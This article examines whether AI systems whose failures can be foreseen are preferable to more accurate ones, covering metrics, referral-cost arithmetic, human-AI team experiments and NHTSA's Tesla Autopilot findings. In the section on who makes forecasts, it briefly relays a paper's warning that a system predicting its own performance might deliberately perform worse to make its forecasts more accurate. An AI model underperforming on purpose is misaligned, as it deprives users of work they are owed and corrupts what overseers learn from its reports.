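# Objections to trading AI accuracy for predictable failures

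## What it means for an AI system's failures to be predictable

People usually compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems by accuracy, the share of tasks on which each succeeds. A task is one input or job that somebody scores as a success or a failure. Accuracy doesn't measure whether failures are predictable, meaning that someone can tell beforehand which tasks the system will fail. If users can tell, they may give those tasks to a person or another system, a step known as referral or rejection. If not, they have to check everything or accept the failures.

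Some researchers conclude that a system whose failures people can foresee may be preferable to one that is right more often but fails without warning. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a research field of that name, argues for putting predictability ahead of performance. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for forecasts of failure, illustrates the idea with two self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, so a human can take over after dark. The other does better overall but misses pedestrians at random, so its driver never knows when to intervene. The paper judges the first system safer. Critics object that a foreseen failure can still do great harm, that buyers will take the most capable system anyway, that better forecasts would make a weaker system unnecessary, and that people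 can learn little about rare catastrophes from ordinary errors. Both sides use the word "predictable", which has at least three meanings.

### Output, success and repetition

Predicting what an AI system will produce is different from predicting where it will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a classifier that attaches the same label to everything. If a spam filter passed every message as genuine, people could predict its output, but to predict its errors they would need to know which messages were spam, which is the problem the filter was meant to solve. A company that asks a language model for a marketing speech hopes for wording it could not have guessed, but wants to know beforehand whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offending anyone and persuade the audience.

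In this debate, an AI system's failures are predictable to the extent that a given predictor can tell which tasks the system will fail. The predictor must judge whether the output will be good, without having to predict the output itself.

A third meaning is that a system succeeds or fails on the same tasks each time it runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step jobs with software tools. They describe an airline agent that gets the same refund request five times, approves it three times and denies it twice. They call this kind of sameness outcome consistency and measure it separately from predictability. For each task they take the success rate *p* over repeated runs, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. A task that always goes the same way scores 1, and a task that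 succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent with 60% accuracy can therefore score anywhere from 0.04, if it has a 60% chance of success on every task, to 1, if it always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks.

Consistency helps in predicting a system's failures, but it isn't enough. Suppose a system fails on the same 100 tasks out of 1,000 every time, and those 100 look just like the rest. Running all 1,000 tasks would reveal which ones it fails, but not how to tell whether it will fail a new one.

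### Who makes the forecast, and when

A success predictor estimates the chance that a system will succeed on a task. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes three kinds: people, the system itself, and a separate model.

People often predict an AI system's failures informally, as when a user doesn't ask a chatbot a question because the answer will probably be poor. The system can also estimate its own chance of success, either through the probabilities it computes while generating text or by giving a percentage when asked. A separate model, often called an assessor in the literature, can make the prediction too, and it typically learns from records of past tasks and their outcomes. The baseline assessors in *PredictaBoard* convert the text of a question into a list of numbers and feed these to a standard classifier, so they can predict a system's success without access to the system.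 *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) instead prompts a language model with another model's name and a question to predict whether that model will answer correctly.

Some assessors also use the system's internal activations. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded a language model's activations after it had processed a question but before it began to answer. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of those activations, to predict whether the answer would be correct. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) applies the same technique to mathematics and programming. Because a language model's output is partly random, the paper treats success on a question as a rate over repeated attempts.

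Each kind of predictor has drawbacks. A system's estimate of its own performance draws only on what that system has seen, whereas a separate assessor model can pool the records of many systems and can forecast safety or cost as well as correctness. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also warns that a system responsible for predicting its own performance has two goals that may conflict, and that it might perform worse in order to make its forecasts more accurate. A separate assessor, however, has to be trained on test results that somebody must collect.

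Whether a failure is predictable depends on when the forecast is made as well as who makes it. An anticipative forecast is made before the system runs, and a reactive one after the output exists but before anyone acts on it. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) uses prompts to get both kinds from a language model. For the anticipative forecast, the model is given a problem, told not to solve it, and asked for its confidence from 0 to 100%. For the reactive forecast, it is given the same problem with its own answer and asked how likely that answer is to be correct.

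Later forecasts tend to be better, since working through a problem can reveal difficulties that aren't apparent from the question. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports mostly modest gains from waiting, with the largest in mathematics. But later forecasts can take much longer. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a forecast from the prompt alone took 25 to 44 milliseconds, while one made after the response took tens to hundreds of seconds.

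It can be unclear whether a prediction was made before or after the system attempted the task. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they reply, could solve a short task when asked only to estimate their chances. For that reason, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) left hidden reasoning out of its test on single-step tasks. In Pacchiardi and colleagues' benchmark, an assessor may use the system's internal activations on the input but never its output. This avoids running tasks that will predictably fail, and it keeps persuasive but wrong answers from influencing the assessor's prediction.

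A forecast that an agent will fail may come too late to prevent the failure. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished the task. This is a fair way to measure self-knowledge, but if the agent has already issued a refund, a low rating can only prompt someone to undo the damage.

### A definition of unpredictability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* turns these ideas into a formula. In its simplest version, for a system without memory, the unpredictability *Q* is

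*Q* = min over *f* in *F*(*b*) of E[ *S*( *f*(*i*, *s*, *u*), *v* ) ]

Here *i* is a task, *s* the system and *u* the user. The predictor *f* takes these and returns a forecast of the outcome *v*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. *S* is a penalty for the gap between forecast and outcome, and E averages that penalty over the tasks the system will meet. *F*(*b*) is a family of predictors that somebody could build within a budget *b* of data, computation, memory or time. Unpredictability is the minimum average penalty that any predictor in *F*(*b*) can achieve.

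The penalty should be a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. Otherwise a forecaster might lower its penalty by exaggerating, and the wrong predictor would have the lowest penalty.

Under this definition, how predictable a system is depends heavily on the family of predictors and the budget. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. The success of one depends on how winding the road is, and that of another on how foggy it is. A simple curve with a single input predicts either of these well. Two more depend on both road and fog, so they need a predictor with two inputs. The last two show no pattern that such simple curves can capture, though a richer family might capture one if it exists. A claim that a system is unpredictable is therefore incomplete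 unless it specifies to whom and with what resources. And since the definition uses the best predictor in the family, the loss of any particular predictor sets only an upper limit on *Q*, because a high loss may be due to the predictor rather than the system.

Some of the loss may be impossible to eliminate. Suppose a system succeeds on a task at random with probability 0.7. The best possible forecast is 0.7. If the penalty is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, that forecast still loses 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21 on average, and no amount of data or computing power can reduce it. Consistency therefore matters here too, because random variation from run to run limits how predictable a system can be.

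Under this formula, a system that always fails counts as perfectly predictable, because the forecast "it will fail" is right every time and the loss is zero. A system that always succeeds is also perfectly predictable, but only the second system is useful, so predictability can never be the only aim. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a benchmark that ranked entries on forecasting quality alone would put a model that always fails first. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends considering performance and predictability together and seeking systems for which no alternative is better on one without being worse on the other.

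### Two example systems and how to measure them

Two imaginary systems show what the usual measures capture. Each attempts the same 1,000 tasks.

The accurate system succeeds on 900 of the 1,000 tasks. There is no way to tell in advance which 100 it will fail, so the best forecast for every task is a 90% chance of success.

The predictable system succeeds on only 800 of the 1,000 tasks, but a success predictor flags 200 tasks as likely failures. The system succeeds on 98% of the 800 unflagged tasks (784 successes, 16 failures) and 8% of the 200 flagged ones (16 successes, 184 failures). The predictor's forecasts match these rates, giving each unflagged task a 98% chance of success and each flagged task an 8% chance.

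Forecasts are calibrated when the stated chances of success match the observed success rates. For example, about 80% of the tasks with a forecast of 80% should succeed. Calibrated forecasts don't necessarily help users choose which tasks to check. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the accurate system's forecasts are useless for this purpose, even though they are exactly right on average. Rabanser and colleagues describe a code-reviewing agent with the same defect, whose confidence is about 70% in every review, whether or not the review is sound.

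Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. The common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For the accurate system every comparison is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. The predictable system has 800 × 200 = 160,000 pairs of a success and a failure. The success has the higher forecast in 784 × 184 = 144,256 of them, and 15,488 are ties. Counting half the ties gives 152,000 out of 160,000, or 0.95. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every forecast would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.95.

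The Brier score is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. The accurate system's forecasts score 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The predictable system's forecasts score 0.030, which is the average of 0.0196 on unflagged tasks and 0.0736 on flagged ones, weighted by their shares.

Brier scores need care when the systems differ in accuracy. As Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, a predictor that always states the system's average success rate *q* scores *q*(1 − *q*), which shrinks as *q* nears 1. If a system succeeded on 99% of tasks and its failures were as hard to predict as the accurate system's, its Brier score would be about 0.01, better than the predictable system's 0.030, although no one could identify any of its failures in advance. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* offers the Brier score as a suitable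 penalty in its definition, so a system can become less "unpredictable" in that formal sense just by failing less. *PredictaBoard* includes a corrected version, Winkler's score, which gives 0 to a predictor that always states the average and 1 to a perfect one. The accurate system scores 0 on this measure, and the predictable system scores 0.81.

A user cannot tell from any of these numbers how much work to entrust to a system. Pacchiardi and colleagues address this with the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy on the tasks kept against the share of tasks referred, starting with those judged least likely to succeed. The accurate system's curve is flat because its referrals are no better than random. Whether it refers 10% of its tasks or 50%, its accuracy on the rest is still 90%. The predictable system's curve starts lower, at 80%, and rises to 98% once all 200 flagged tasks have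 been referred. It is flat after that, since the 16 remaining failures are indistinguishable from the remaining successes. Failures on tasks that the predictor did not flag are called residual failures.

A user can read the predictably valid region off the curve. This is the largest share of tasks the user can keep while the error rate among them stays within a chosen tolerance. Tasks with equal forecasts must be kept or dropped together, because a cut-off on the forecast can't separate them. Suppose the user tolerates errors on at most 5% of the tasks kept. The accurate system errs on 10% of tasks however many are kept, so the user can keep none of them. With the predictable system, the user can keep the 800 unflagged tasks, which have a 2% error rate. If the tolerance rises to 10%, the user can keep all 1,000 tasks with the accurate system but still only 800 with the predictable one, because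 adding the flagged tasks would raise its error rate to 20%.

| Measure | Accurate system | Predictable system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.030 |
| Tasks kept, errors capped at 5% | none | 80% |
| Tasks kept, errors capped at 10% | all | 80% |

Which system is more useful depends on the error rate the user will tolerate. If the limit is 1%, neither system can keep any cases. The predictable system is more useful at limits from 2% to just under 10%, and the accurate one is more useful from 10% to just under 20%. From 20% upward, both keep every case. A single summary figure hides these differences. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which averages accuracy over every possible rate of referral, is about 0.96 for the predictable system and 0.90 for the accurate one, and would mislead a user who accepts a 10% error rate.

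Real systems show the same dependence. Pacchiardi and colleagues paired 41 language models with 12 assessors each, and the order of the leading pairs changed as they tightened the tolerance from 20% to 10% and then to 5%. The right tolerance depends on the harm from an error and the burden of referring a task, so it cannot be determined from any measure of forecasting quality.

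## The case for choosing the more predictable system

Researchers who favour predictable systems differ over how much accuracy they would give up. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* takes the strongest position, stating in its abstract that predictability "should be prioritised over performance". The argument starts from general-purpose systems such as chatbots, which users can ask anything, so nobody can write a complete specification and verify that the system meets it. Average accuracy is also of limited use to someone who needs to know whether the system will handle a particular request. On this view, the realistic option is for developers to find out where the system works and use it only there. The paper calls this area the validity envelope, which it defines as the largest set of tasks on which average performance stays above a chosen floor and the forecasts stay within a chosen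 margin of error. A system that breaks easily can therefore still be useful to people who know its envelope.

The paper adds reasons from law and oversight. Liability for harm depends on whether another decision could have avoided a foreseeable risk, so unforeseeable failures make it hard to hold anyone responsible. And a supervisor who can't tell when a system is likely to fail doesn't know when to step in, so her presence may only give a false sense of security.

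The body of the paper is more cautious than the abstract, saying that more predictable systems are preferable "all else being equal". Its six imaginary cars all have the same average performance, so choosing the predictable one sacrifices no performance. Hardly anyone would object to that. The disputed claim is that predictability can be worth some accuracy, and on this the paper recommends balancing the two. Its example comes from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which software agents navigate a simulated world to find rewards. An entry called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru, but much less predictable. The paper suggests that a plot of accuracy against predictability could favour Juohmaru, but such a plot would show only that neither agent beats the other on both measures. The paper doesn't specify how much accuracy a given gain in predictability is worth,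 which a buyer would need to know to choose between them.

Rabanser and colleagues draw their version of the argument from safety engineering. In their main text, they prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably, though in an appendix they call the former only "often preferable". They point out that nuclear engineers list the ways a reactor can fail and estimate the probability of each, and that many safety systems switch to a restricted safe mode when uncertainty gets too high. These precedents only partly support the preference, because engineers in these fields also insist that serious failures be rare, and they don't usually accept more failures in exchange for predictability. Aviation certification, for example, aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

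In the same paper, the preference for predictability depends on how much freedom the system has. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, since a person reviews its work before it takes effect. The paper calls the same agent unacceptable if it acts alone.

Rabanser and colleagues also answer the suggestion that predictability will improve on its own as accuracy rises. They concede that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly predictable, but current agents are far from perfect. Of two equally accurate agents, the one that fails on a fixed and identifiable set of tasks is easier to debug and guard against. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictability stopped mattering. They ask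 developers to report reliability "alongside accuracy, not instead of it", which is a much milder demand than choosing the less accurate system.

### The two cars

In the self-driving comparison from Pacchiardi and colleagues, System A fails predictably at night and performs worse overall than System B, which fails at random. A driver who owns System A knows before setting off whether the trip will run past sunset, and can plan to take the wheel. The owner of System B can watch the road the whole time, which removes much of the benefit of the system, or stop watching and accept the failures.

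The verdict that System A is safer compares each car together with its driver, so it depends on how well the driver does. Suppose a third of encounters with pedestrians happen at night and a human driver misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If the driver always takes over at night, System A and its driver miss one pedestrian in 30,000 overall. System B would be safer if it missed fewer than one in 30,000 by itself, however random its misses were. Pacchiardi and colleagues give no figures for the cars and don't state this condition.

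They do give figures for a similar comparison between two question-answering systems. One is 66% accurate, and its success predictor has a Brier score of 0.132. The other is 50% accurate, but its predictor has a much better score of 0.029. When the user tolerates errors on 1%, 5% or 10% of the tasks kept, the less accurate system is the better choice because the user can keep more of its tasks.

That ranking leaves out the cost of handling the tasks the user doesn't leave to the system. A system that passes half its tasks to a person may or may not be worth buying, depending on what the person charges. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a measure based on costs could account for this, but they didn't adopt one for their benchmark because costs differ between applications.

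### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for deciding when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* sets out a version of this rule in which the system should abstain whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining.

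Let *C* be the cost of a failure, *r* the cost of referring a task, and *q* the chance that the system will fail on it. If the user keeps the task, the expected cost is *qC*. If the user refers it to a person who always gets it right, the cost is *r*. Referral is therefore cheaper when

*qC* > *r*, or equivalently *q* > *r*/*C*.

If a failure costs $1,000 and a referral costs $50, the user should refer every task with more than a 5% chance of failure. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a referral costs as much as a failure, the user never has a reason to refer a task. *Classification with rejection based on cost-sensitive classification* (2021) explains that this is why the usual framework sets the cost of rejection (here, referral) below the cost of an error.

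A user can apply Chow's rule to decide which tasks to refer once the system is in place. To choose between two systems, the user can apply the rule to each and compare the total costs.

### When the predictable system costs less

In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the accurate system fails on 100, all unforeseen. The predictable system fails on 200, but only 16 of those are among the 800 unflagged tasks. We assume for now that the person who receives a referred task always gets it right.

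With the accurate system, every task has a 10% chance of failure, so under Chow's rule, the user either keeps them all or refers them all. Keeping them all costs 100*C*. With the predictable system, it usually makes sense to refer the 200 flagged tasks and keep the rest, which costs 16*C* + 200*r*. The user could also skip the AI and send all 1,000 tasks to the person, which costs 1,000*r*.

| Cost of one referral | Accurate system, all tasks kept | Predictable system, flagged tasks referred | All tasks referred |
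|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01*C* | 100*C* | 18*C* | 10*C* |
| 0.02*C* | 100*C* | 20*C* | 20*C* |
| 0.1*C* | 100*C* | 36*C* | 100*C* |
| 0.3*C* | 100*C* | 76*C* | 300*C* |
| 0.42*C* | 100*C* | 100*C* | 420*C* |
| 0.5*C* | 100*C* | 116*C* | 500*C* |

The predictable system is the cheapest option only when *r* is between 0.02*C* and 0.42*C*. Its advantage is greatest when *r* is 0.1*C*, where it costs 36*C*, compared with 100*C* for each alternative.

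The lower bound comes from the 2% failure rate on unflagged tasks. If a failure costs more than 50 times as much as a referral, even a 2% risk is too high, and a person should handle every task. Suppose a missed tumour costs $1 million and a radiologist charges $100 to read a scan. A referral then costs 0.0001*C*, far below the bound, so neither system should decide any case alone. By this calculation, using no AI is better than using a predictable one when failures are very costly and expert help is cheap.

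The upper bound comes from the number of failures that the referrals prevent. Compared with the accurate system, the predictable one refers 200 tasks and has 84 fewer failures, or 0.42 fewer per referral. If a referral costs more than 0.42*C*, preventing those failures isn't worth it. For example, if the owner of a program that sorts holiday photos would pay a dollar to avoid a wrong label and 50 cents to avoid checking one, she should choose the more accurate program, even though its mistakes are random.

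The same arithmetic works for any pair of systems. Suppose the accurate system fails on a share *e* of all tasks. The predictable one refers a share *ρ*, and its residual failures make up a share *f* of all tasks. It is the cheapest option when

*f*/(1 − *ρ*) < *r*/*C* < (*e* − *f*)/*ρ*.

The left side is the failure rate on the unflagged tasks. A little algebra shows that the range is empty unless that rate is below *e*. So whatever a referral costs, a less accurate system can be the better choice only if it fails less often on its unflagged tasks than the more accurate system does on all its tasks.

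A buyer can also work out how much accuracy the forecasts are worth. When a referral costs 0.1*C*, the predictable system, which is 80% accurate, costs the same as an unpredictable one that is 96.4% accurate (36 failures per 1,000 tasks), because most of its failures are foreseen. When a referral costs 0.3*C*, the equivalent accuracy falls to 92.4%. A system that exceeds the equivalent accuracy costs less than the predictable one, even if its failures are completely random. Proponents can therefore measure predictability against accuracy, which the comparison of Sparklemotion and Juohmaru did not allow, but the equivalent accuracy changes with every application.

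*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2022 experiment in which Zhou and colleagues used four versions of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, to put messy data into a standard format. A small assessor predicted which items the models would get wrong. By rejecting every item with a predicted chance of success below 1%, the researchers avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Accuracy rose from 55.2% on all items to 69.2% on those they kept.

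These figures imply that they rejected about 21% of the items and that the remaining failures made up about 24% of all items. With that cut-off, referring the rejected items to a reliable person would be cheaper than keeping or referring everything if each referral cost between about 0.31*C* and 0.96*C*. Below 0.31*C*, it would be cheaper to have the person do the whole job. The experiment shows that forecasts can make a mediocre system more useful, but it doesn't test whether anyone should give up a better system to get them.

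### Training a model for its human partner

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) tested that trade more directly in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* They argue that predictable performance may be worth "a slight sacrifice in AI accuracy", and they tried to build models that were slightly less accurate but more predictable.

In their setting, a classifier gives a person a recommendation along with its confidence. The person either accepts the recommendation without further thought or ignores it and solves the task alone. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses *β*. Solving the task costs an extra *λ* in time and effort, and a person who does so is right with probability *a*. A rational person who trusts the stated confidence will accept the recommendation when that confidence is at least

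*a* − *λ*/(1 + *β*).

This is Chow's rule in different notation. The difference in value between a right and a wrong decision, 1 + *β*, corresponds to *C*. The loss from a referral is the effort *λ* plus the expected loss from the person's own mistakes, (1 − *a*)(1 + *β*). In the main experiments the person never makes mistakes, *β* is 1 and *λ* is 0.5, so the person accepts any recommendation with a confidence of 75% or more. The loss from a referral is then a quarter of the loss from a failure, which is within the range where the predictable system in the example does better.

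Ordinary training rewards a classifier for accuracy on all tasks, including those the person will end up solving, where its accuracy doesn't help the team. Bansal and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that separates two groups of points with a straight line. The most accurate line classifies one cluster of points correctly but runs so close to it that the classifier's confidence is low, so the person has to do those tasks. Another line runs well clear of that cluster but misclassifies a different one. This lowers overall accuracy, but the person can safely accept more of the classifier's recommendations.

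The researchers replaced the usual training objective with the team's expected payoff to get this effect. But whenever the classifier is unsure, the person takes over and the payoff is constant, so small changes to the model don't affect the payoff and training can't find improvements. Models that started from random settings were unsure about nearly everything and never improved, so Bansal and colleagues instead retrained the most accurate classifier.

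The researchers used two synthetic datasets and four real ones. The real datasets covered German credit applications, credit-risk records from the company FICO, predictions of reoffending, and deaths among hospital patients in the MIMIC medical database. They trained a simple linear classifier and a small neural network on each dataset and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data.

The clearest gains came on synthetic data. On a dataset modelled on the straight-line example, the linear classifier's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.3%, yet its expected payoff rose from 0.524 by 0.102 according to the results table (0.082 according to the text). The best result on real data came from the hospital dataset, where the linear classifier's expected payoff rose from 0.694 to 0.760 and its accuracy dropped by only 0.4 percentage points, the kind of slight sacrifice the researchers had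 in mind. The retrained models made more high-confidence predictions and lost accuracy mainly on tasks the person would have taken over anyway.

On the other real datasets, the training produced either no gain or a gain that did not come from using the AI. The German credit data showed no gain with the linear classifier and a loss of 0.027 with the neural network. On the FICO data, the expected payoff rose from 0.487 to 0.500, which is exactly what a person earns by solving every task alone. The linear classifier now gave low confidence to every prediction, and its accuracy had fallen by nearly 25 points. The payoff on the reoffending data also ended at 0.500. In these cases the training had in effect removed the AI from the team, which may be the right decision but is not evidence for a predictable AI.

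A more serious problem is that the payoff calculated from the decisions' actual outcomes, which Bansal and colleagues call empirical utility, fell after retraining on all four real datasets and with both kinds of model. On the hospital data, the linear classifier's payoff fell from 0.800 to 0.765. On the FICO data it fell from 0.575 to 0.500, so the team would have done better with the original, more accurate classifier.

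The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the training objective and the final measure. Such a mismatch arises because their formula scores an accepted recommendation using the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Suppose the model makes a batch of recommendations with 80% confidence and 80% are right. The actual payoff averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, more than the 0.5 from a person working alone. But the formula gives 0.6 for each correct recommendation and −0.6 for each wrong one, so its average is only 0.36, which is below the person's 0.5. Training therefore pushes the model either to become more confident or to hand the person tasks that would be better left to the model.

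Better training might still find useful models. Bansal and colleagues cut each real dataset down to its two most informative features and searched exhaustively for the linear classifier with the highest empirical payoff. When tested on new data, these classifiers beat the most accurate one by 0.005 for the hospital dataset and 0.007 for the reoffending dataset. They did slightly worse on the two credit datasets, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. The synthetic example shows that the most accurate model isn't always the best partner, but on the real datasets a less accurate one had at most a tiny advantage.

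The gain in expected payoff was also larger when the person was less reliable. On the hospital data, it was 0.127 with a person who was right 80% of the time and 0.066 with one who never erred. On most datasets, the gain shrank as the penalty for mistakes, *β*, increased. When *β* rose from 1 to 3 and then to 5, the gain on the hospital data fell from 0.066 to 0.008 and then to nothing, although on the German credit data it rose from nothing to 0.118. This mostly fits the lower bound in the cost calculation, since a higher penalty makes it sensible to leave more of the work to the person.

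These experiments used a formula in place of real people. The formula represents a user who trusts the AI's stated confidence completely and is equally good at every task. Bansal and colleagues say that studies with real users are the next step.

### What the case assumes

The case depends first on predicting failures well enough. The example predictor has an AUROC of 0.95. Suppose instead that it flagged 200 tasks of which only 100 were failures, leaving 100 failures among the other 800. Its AUROC would be about 0.69, and the failure rate on unflagged tasks would be 12.5%, worse than the accurate system's 10%. The predictable system would then never be the best choice, whatever a referral cost. Few of the baseline assessors that Pacchiardi and colleagues tested did noticeably better than guessing, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. Errors in the stated probabilities are also a problem.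 *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when there are such errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input.

Referral also requires a fallback that can do the referred tasks. The calculation assumed a person who never fails. If the person sometimes fails, *r* must include the expected cost of those failures. Tasks that are hard for the system may be hard for people too. If a person would get half of the flagged tasks wrong, each referral costs at least 0.5*C* before anyone is paid, and the accurate system is cheaper. The fallback also has to be available in time. A driver can plan to take over at dusk, but a company that expects 200 referrals a week and gets them all on Monday morning may have nobody free to handle them.

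The predictable system costs less only if people act on enough of the forecasts. Suppose a referral costs 0.1*C* and people refer a random share of the flagged tasks, while the system attempts the rest and mostly fails. The total cost is 36*C* if they refer all the flagged tasks and 200*C*, twice the cost of the accurate system, if they refer none. The two systems break even when people refer about 61% of the flagged tasks. That share would have to be higher if users had to make the forecasts themselves, because people barely beat chance at predicting GPT-4's successes in a test that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite.

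Finally, the calculation assigns the same cost *C* to every failure, including the 16 unpredicted ones. These residual failures could well be worse than ordinary ones, because people may stop checking the tasks that the predictor has cleared. With referrals at 0.1*C*, the predictable system loses its advantage once the average residual failure costs five times as much as an ordinary one. Bansal and colleagues raise this concern about their own model, in which the person accepts every confident recommendation without checking it. They call that policy potentially dangerous in real settings, since a system with a good record can still fail in unexpected ways when conditions change.

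## The objection that a foreseen failure can still do severe harm

The calculation that favours the predictable system depends on someone reliable taking over the tasks the system would fail. Critics object that people can foresee a failure and still be unable to prevent it. For example, an accurate flood warning is little help to a town with one road out and an hour to evacuate.

A forecast of failure can prevent harm only if it comes early enough for someone to respond. There also has to be a fallback, which a clinic lacks if it bought a diagnostic system because it has no specialist. Finally, someone has to be able to withhold the task from the system. A company that has published a model for anyone to download can't stop people from using it on the tasks it handles worst.

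### When severity varies

The earlier cost calculation gave every failure the same cost, *C*. If severity varies from task to task, the expected harm is

*H* = Σ(tasks run) *qᵢCᵢ* + Σ(tasks referred) *rᵢ*

Here *qᵢ* is the chance that the system fails on task *i*, *Cᵢ* is the severity of that failure, and *rᵢ* is the loss from referring the task, including any harm from delay or from the fallback's mistakes.

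The forecast doesn't appear in the formula, so it can reduce harm only by leading someone to move a task from the first sum to the second. The move helps only if *rᵢ* is less than *qᵢCᵢ*. This is Chow's rule with a separate threshold for each task. Suppose a referral means a loss of 0.1*C*. An ordinary task, where failure means a loss of *C*, is worth referring when its chance of failure exceeds 10%. A task where failure means a loss of 100*C* is worth referring when the chance exceeds 0.1%. The user therefore needs to know how large the loss from a failure would be, as well as how likely the failure is.

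### Two changes to the cost example

In the example of 1,000 tasks, with referrals at 0.1*C*, the accurate system costs 100*C* and the predictable one 36*C*.

Now suppose there is no useful fallback, so that withholding a task does as much harm as failing it (*r* = *C*). The accurate system still does 100*C* of harm. The predictable one, which is right 80% of the time, does 200*C* if it attempts everything. If the user withholds the 200 flagged tasks, the total rises to 216*C*, with 200*C* from the withheld tasks and 16*C* from the failures that weren't flagged. The extra 16*C* comes from the flagged tasks that the system would have got right. The predictor is as accurate as before, with an AUROC of 0.95, but it no longer helps the user reduce harm.

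In many real cases, the fallback can reach some tasks in time but not others. A flagged task that the fallback can't reach does as much harm as one that a user declines to refer, so the earlier break-even point of about 61% also applies.

The second change makes the 16 residual failures worse than ordinary ones. With referrals back at 0.1*C*, the accurate system is better once each residual failure is more than five times as harmful as an ordinary one, so a few sufficiently severe unpredicted failures can outweigh all the failures that the predictor caught.

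But this result depends on the accurate system's failures being ordinary. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 tasks are dangerous ones on which any failure does 100*C* of harm, and that they look like the rest. On average, the accurate system fails on one of them, which brings its total to 199*C*. If the dangerous tasks are as common among the flagged tasks as elsewhere, the predictable system's total is only about 52*C*. High stakes alone therefore don't favour the accurate system. The objection holds only if severe failures are concentrated among those the predictor misses, perhaps because people stop checking the tasks it has cleared.

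### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, with automatic steering within the lane. The driver must keep watching the road and take over when necessary. In August 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began an investigation because Teslas using Autopilot had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of earlier accidents.

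Tesla had warned in the owner's manual that Autopilot had limitations in conditions such as roads other than limited-access highways, poor visibility, and rain, snow or ice. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes 106 crashes that the agency had examined closely. In about a quarter of them, the main factor appeared to be the use of Autopilot in such conditions. In about half, the driver failed to intervene or intervened ineffectively.

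NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the investigation in April 2024. It set aside 489 of them for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the other 467 included at least 13 fatal crashes, with 14 deaths, in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role.

The most clearly documented weakness was loss of grip in conditions such as wet roads, where Tesla recommended against using Autopilot. This happened in 145 of the 467 crashes, but the crash table in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) lists no deaths among them. All 13 fatal crashes were among the 211 in which the front of the car struck something in its path. At least one of the fatal crashes also fits a limitation in the manual. In July 2023, in Warrenton, Virginia, a Tesla hit a tractor-trailer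 that was turning across a rural highway, which was not a limited-access road because it had cross traffic.

Drivers often had time to act. In 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. That time was at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it was more than ten. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

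The car's own checks didn't catch this inattention, and drivers crashed even though they had met Tesla's criteria for staying engaged. In the 16 crashes at emergency or roadworks scenes that NHTSA had analysed by 2022, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact on average. The agency had detailed data on 11 of these crashes, and in those the cars had registered the drivers' hands on the wheel.

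NHTSA held Tesla's design partly responsible. In its closing summary, the agency wrote that the gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". It had said in 2022 that a driver's misuse of a system doesn't necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes that misuse foreseeable. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with similar systems from other manufacturers and called Tesla an "industry outlier". For example, when a driver adjusted the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, while the other systems paused and resumed by themselves. The agency thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

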